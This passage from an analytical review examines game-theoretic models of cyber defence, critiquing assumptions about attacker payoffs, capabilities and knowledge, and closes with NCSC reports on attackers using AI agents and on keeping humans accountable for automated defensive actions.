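The largest intrusion game that Lin and colleagues solved exactly had only eight points. For false data injection, Lakshminarayana and colleagues found an exact equilibrium only for the 14-bus grid, with five possible defences. They calculated payoffs for the 118-bus grid but no equilibrium, so a study that tests a method on a large grid has not necessarily solved a large game.

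The entry for persistent threats gives the size of the graph after the researchers reduced it. CyGym's Volt Typhoon game also models a persistent threat, with up to 20 machines. In the denial-of-service simulations, each strategy could control many clients and servers, so the count of 20 strategies is a poor measure of the simulated network's size. Adding clients would slow each run without adding strategies, whereas allowing new combinations of attacks would enlarge the game itself.

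## How realistic the assumptions are

An exact solution to a game can still be bad advice if the model's assumptions about players, actions and payoffs are unrealistic. Collins and colleagues examined those assumptions in 80 papers to try to explain why, as far as they know, working defenders rarely use game theory.

### The survey of 80 papers

They searched Google Scholar for six phrases, such as "intrusion detection system game" and "stealthy game", and ran each search twice, once for papers from 2017 to 2022 and once for the five most cited papers of any date. Removing duplicates and papers outside their scope cut the 147 results to 80.

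The survey covers 15 papers on tuning intrusion detection, 26 on persistent threats, 28 on moving target defence and 12 on whether companies share information about threats (one paper seems to be counted twice). It has no category for DDoS or false data injection, although a signalling game about DDoS appears under persistent threats. It therefore provides little direct evidence about power grids. Its searches also ended before CyGym and most of the other recent methods appeared.

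Most of the models (76%) have exactly two players, and 79% use a Nash equilibrium or a variant such as the Stackelberg equilibrium. Every kind of model requires the defender to know who the players are and everything they can do. All but the Bayesian games typically also require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs.

Collins and colleagues also list twelve things that a player might have to know, and they found no paper that states all twelve. This test is slightly unfair, since they introduced three of the twelve concepts themselves: the ranges of possible attackers, capabilities and payoffs, as opposed to those in the game being solved. But their complaint is sound, because a defender who wants to use one of these models often has to work out from the text what to measure.

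For intrusion detection, they look for guidance on when to raise an alarm, use of the state of the surrounding network, a way to update the model over time, and allowance for uncertainty about who is attacking and why. They find only the guidance. Their harshest criticism is that no model in this group learns the attacker's payoffs or accounts for bad estimates. The learning method of Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar partly answers this criticism because it doesn't need the attacker's payoffs, but it takes many rounds.

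A realistic model of persistent threats would include unreliable alerts, a network in which some computers matter more than others, distinct attack stages, and uncertainty about the attackers, their capabilities and their payoffs. FlipIt captures stealth but none of these other features. Bayesian games cover the network and some of the uncertainty, but usually assume that the defender can see the attacker's past actions. Other models link separate games, one for each stage, but leave out stealth and learning about the attacker. No model includes every feature, but CyGym comes closer than those above. It has anomaly scores, a network and unknown zero-days, but it has no distinct stages and assumes the defender knows how likely each zero-day is.

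### Known payoffs

The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs is least realistic for persistent threats. Ransom payments roughly indicate what a criminal gang earns, but a stolen design may have no market price, and only the spies know what it is worth to them. Collins and colleagues suggest using data on the cost of exploits to estimate what an attack costs. That would help with FlipIt, where the best reset schedule depends heavily on the attacker's cost, but the defender still wouldn't know what the attacker hopes to gain.

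Defenders have a better chance of measuring their own payoffs. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, do this for the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, a casino company whose attackers got in by deceiving the IT help desk. Their system decides when to isolate a network automatically:

1. Take the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard rating of security flaws, and divide it by the maximum score. The result, 0.739, serves as the probability that an attack succeeds.
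2. Simulate yearly losses 10,000 times with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating losses in money. The average is \$92.58 million.
3. Set the cost of isolating the network at \$15 million.
4. Isolate the network when the probability of an attack in progress reaches

$$\mu^* = \frac{15}{0.739 \times 92.58} = 21.9\%.$$

Assumptions are easier to check when payoffs are dollar amounts instead of invented numbers, and several here are doubtful. The \$15 million is the ransom that another casino company, Caesars, reportedly paid, and it has no clear connection to the cost of disconnecting a network. The yearly loss already includes the 0.739 probability of success, so the formula counts that probability twice. Hossain and Calboreanu's ranges imply an average loss of \$113.5 million per incident, which gives the corrected threshold in the table.

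| Version | Isolate the network when the probability of attack reaches |
|---|---|
| As published | 21.9% |
| Success probability counted once | 17.9% |
| Isolation costs \$5 million | 7.3% |
| Isolation costs \$35 million | 51.1% |
| Average yearly loss is \$200 million | 10.1% |

A CVSS score rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, not the probability that an attack will succeed. Dividing the score by its maximum to get a probability implies that attacks on the easiest flaws always succeed. Hossain and Calboreanu describe the help-desk route as the easiest possible kind of access, so their method should give it a probability of 1 instead of 0.739.

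The starting probability of a breach matters as much as the payoffs. The paper assumes a 2% chance of an active breach on any given day, and one alert from a good sensor raises that to 38%, enough to justify isolating the network. But it also estimates only 1.14 serious attempts a year, or about a 0.3% chance of one beginning on a given day. If the starting probability is 0.3%, the same alert raises it to only 9%, and the system should wait.

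Hossain and Calboreanu call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game, but the attacker's payoff does not appear in the threshold. This helps a defender who cannot estimate that payoff, but the formula also leaves out how an attacker might respond to the rule, for example by working slowly enough to keep the estimated probability below 21.9%.

In their 100-second simulation, an attack began at 35 seconds and the system isolated the network at 58 seconds. They conclude that fast isolation significantly restricts an intruder's movement between machines. The simulation can't support that conclusion because it contained only counts of security events and didn't model individual machines.

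The best remedy for unknown payoffs is to choose a strategy that does reasonably well across a plausible range of them. Kouam and Rass cite work by Ma, Han and colleagues that minimises the defender's largest regret over several types of attacker, where regret is the gap between what the defender gets and the best result possible against that type. In FlipIt, for example, suppose an attack might use resources worth either 4 or 1.25 weeks of control to the attacker. Resetting every eight weeks can then lead to a regret of 0.45, compared with 0.275 for resetting every 2.5 weeks. The defender should therefore choose the shorter of these two schedules, unless the lower figure for the attacker's resources seems very unlikely.

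### Known attacker capabilities

The assumption that the defender knows everything the attacker can do also fails most clearly for persistent threats. Collins and colleagues call it fundamentally incompatible with stealthy attack. A zero-day, for example, is by definition missing from the defender's list of possible attacks. An incomplete list weakens even zero-sum games, because they limit the defender's losses only against attacks in the model. In the power-grid game, changing the lines detected hidden line cuts, but false data attacks that the game had not included were still possible.

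The assumption is more reasonable for publicly known flaws. Commercial scanners can list these flaws for each configuration of a system, and Collins and colleagues note that some moving-target games combine such lists with CVSS scores.

One proposal is for the defender to consider several possible sets of attacker capabilities and learn from the attacker's behaviour which one is right. In one version, the attacker's type is the set of system flaws the attacker can exploit. A system with 20 flaws would then allow more than a million types, so a model would have to group the flaws, perhaps by the kind of access they give.

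A more practical remedy is to favour defences that work however the attacker got in. Reinstalling a computer from a clean copy removes most intruders, whether they used a stolen password or a zero-day, though a zero-day may let them return. Inspecting a bottleneck has a similar advantage if it can recognise unfamiliar behaviour.

### A single attacker

Many attackers may probe the same company at once. This matters most in DDoS attacks, because separate floods add up on the same link. In the filtering example, two simultaneous attackers pushed the loss of traffic above the 26% cap. If the game includes their combined attack, the best strategy is to leave the strict filter on permanently, which caps the loss at 30%.

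A game with one attacker is enough to model DDoS, as long as that attacker can combine the attacks that several attackers could launch separately. This is because several attackers acting independently can do no more damage than one who controls all their machines.

That doesn't work for intrusion detection, where the defender needs to know which events come from the same user. In the earlier example with one hostile user in 1,000, a second alert raised the probability that a user was hostile from 8% to 89%. If two harmless employees share an internet address and each triggers one false alert, a defender who treats them as one person will wrongly conclude that this person is 89% likely to be hostile.

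Collins and colleagues recommend treating the number of attackers as unknown and learning it during play. They point out that this depends on attribution, linking each attack to whoever carried it out, which the models usually assume.

### A rational attacker who observes the defence

Stackelberg games assume that the attacker learns the defender's strategy before acting. This fits an espionage group that spends weeks on reconnaissance. It fits ordinary intrusion worst, since many intruders run the same tools against many organisations to see what works. In the alarm game, the defender's expected loss doubles if the attacker doesn't realise that attacking isn't worthwhile.

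Kouam and Rass use a six-node example to examine how much the attacker's knowledge matters. An intruder at A wants to reach T and can take a short route through B, another short route through C, or a long route through D and E. On an unguarded route, the intruder has an 80% chance of reaching T before the defender next intervenes if the route is short, and a 35% chance if it is long. The defender can guard one of the four intermediate nodes, and the guard catches anyone who passes.

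An intruder who can see the guard takes an unguarded short route, so the intruder's success rate is 0.80 wherever the guard is. Kouam and Rass compare this with an intruder who has only beliefs about the guard's location, when the defender doesn't know exactly what those beliefs are. They report that a defence strategy designed for this uncertainty cuts the intruder's average success rate from 0.80 to 0.60.

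Most of the improvement comes from how the comparison is set up. The intruder's success rate is 0.80 when it sees the guard and 0.60 when it doesn't, so the difference reflects secrecy more than strategy. The 0.60 is also an average over placing the guard at B, C, D and E while the intruder always goes through B. The success rate is zero when the guard is at B and 0.80 when the guard is at any of the other three nodes, so a defender who picked one of the four at random would do equally well.

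The intruder's choice of B is also questionable. If the intruder thinks the guard is equally likely to be at any of the four nodes, B and C look equally good. Kouam and Rass then make the guard seem slightly more likely to be at B, but still send the intruder through B. An intruder with those beliefs would prefer C, so the defender should guard C. Kouam and Rass's general point still holds, because a defender who can influence what the intruder believes can set a trap.

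| Guard's position | What the intruder knows or does | Intruder's success |
|---|---|---|
| Any one node | Sees the guard | 0.80 |
| One of the four nodes at random | Always goes through B | 0.60 |
| B | Chooses B or C by coin toss | 0.40 |
| B or C with equal probability | Knows the probabilities but not the position | 0.40 |
| B | Always goes through B | 0 |

Randomising between B and C does better than the reported 0.60, even if the intruder knows the strategy. Kouam and Rass exclude random placements, so their example shows what a defender can gain from secrecy when the defender can't randomise.

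They also prove that a placement designed for the expected beliefs never does worse, on average over those beliefs, than one designed for an intruder who sees everything. This guarantee doesn't apply if the defender is wrong about the beliefs. In the six-node example the defender risks nothing by guessing, because an intruder who sees the guard succeeds 80% of the time in any case. On larger networks, a wrong guess can leave the defender worse off than planning for the fully informed intruder.

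In their larger tests, whether the attacker's knowledge affected the best placement of guards depended on the attack graph. The graph for a mobile industrial robot has 16 nodes, and most routes pass through a few of them. The best placement was the same whatever the attacker knew. With five guards placed this way, attackers succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest routes. The graph for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has 33 nodes and four largely separate ways in. Its best placement depended on what the attacker knew, and attackers succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the defender guarded the shortest routes. All these figures assume that guards never miss an attacker.

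A defender should therefore look for bottlenecks first, since guarding them requires fewer assumptions about the attacker. If there are none, the safest approach is to minimise the worst possible loss, as in a zero-sum game, because this also works against irrational attackers.

### Use in practice

Better evidence that organisations will use these games comes from physical security. From 2007, police at Los Angeles airport used a program called ARMOR to randomise the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. It solved a Bayesian Stackelberg game whose payoffs came from expert estimates, so uncertain payoffs alone do not prevent deployment. But attacks on airports are too rare for anyone to measure how many the program prevented.

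Airport police had several advantages over a network defender. The terminals and roads stayed in the same place, and an attacker had to watch for days to learn the patrol pattern. Moving a checkpoint rarely stops an airport from working. A computer network, by contrast, changes every time someone installs software, an attacker can probe it thousands of times from another country, and a badly chosen response can shut down the service it is meant to protect.

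The most realistic tests in these cases used emulated networks, security testbeds and a prototype in Amazon's cloud. They show that the software can run and respond in time, but none tested the strategies against real attackers on a working network. Hossain and Calboreanu likewise leave exercises with human attackers to future work.

### What AI agents change

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that use AI agents, which it describes in a November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers use software designed for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from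 failures and cost little to run at scale.

Attackers are harder to deter when their costs are lower. If the penalty for getting caught in the alarm game is 0.1 instead of 1, the alarm rate needed to deter an attack rises from 83% to 98%. In FlipIt, the defender stops trying to deter attacks if the attack cost falls far enough.

Kouam and Rass's model shows the effect of speed. If the attacker takes $\lambda$ steps per unit of time on average and the defender intervenes $\lambda_D$ times, the probability that the attacker completes $n$ steps before the next intervention is

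$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D}\right)^n.$$

With two attack steps per intervention, as in their tests, an attacker completes a five-step route 13% of the time. An attacker ten times as fast completes it 78% of the time, unless the defender speeds up as well. Many other games give both players one move per round, which hides the effect of a faster attacker. Collins and colleagues warn that such rounds are unrealistic when the attack is automated and the defence is manual.

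Exhaustive search also weakens the assumption that an attacker picks the best target and leaves the rest alone. In the earlier game with 100 machines, the defender could ignore the 98 least valuable ones because the attacker could strike only one. An agent that attacked all 100 would gain 98 from the neglected machines and at most 6 from the two valuable ones. A model of such an attacker has to allow many simultaneous attacks.

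The tools also make it harder to tell attackers apart. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools. A defender who finds Artex on a network therefore learns little about the type of attacker.

In other ways, the current tools make the models more realistic. In its November post, the NCSC found no new weaknesses or capabilities in these attacks and said that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. A list of known flaws therefore covers most of what these agents do. The agents are also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. In its December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the agency warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation, so the list may not stay adequate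 for long.

Defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, argues that attackers face mainly technical problems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the reasons. An attacking program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defending program often can't tell whether it has succeeded. Defensive actions also affect live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for it, which slows the defence.

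The missing signal is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which needs a measure of success to learn from. In a simulator such as CyGym, researchers can reward the defender for cleaning a compromised machine because the simulator tracks which machines are compromised. On a real network, nobody may know whether a reset removed an intruder or needlessly interrupted someone's work.

Chismon's post proposes judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, moving a few clients to another proxy suits automation better than isolating a whole company, because it affects fewer people and is easy to undo. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and says autonomous defence isn't yet ready to rely on.

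The NCSC is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and respond to attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the system will need AI that is reliable and explainable enough for organisations to use with confidence on working systems. A threshold rule is fairly easy to explain, because an operator can see which probability and costs led to a decision. A neural network trained in a simulator is much harder to explain, even if its strategy is close to an equilibrium.
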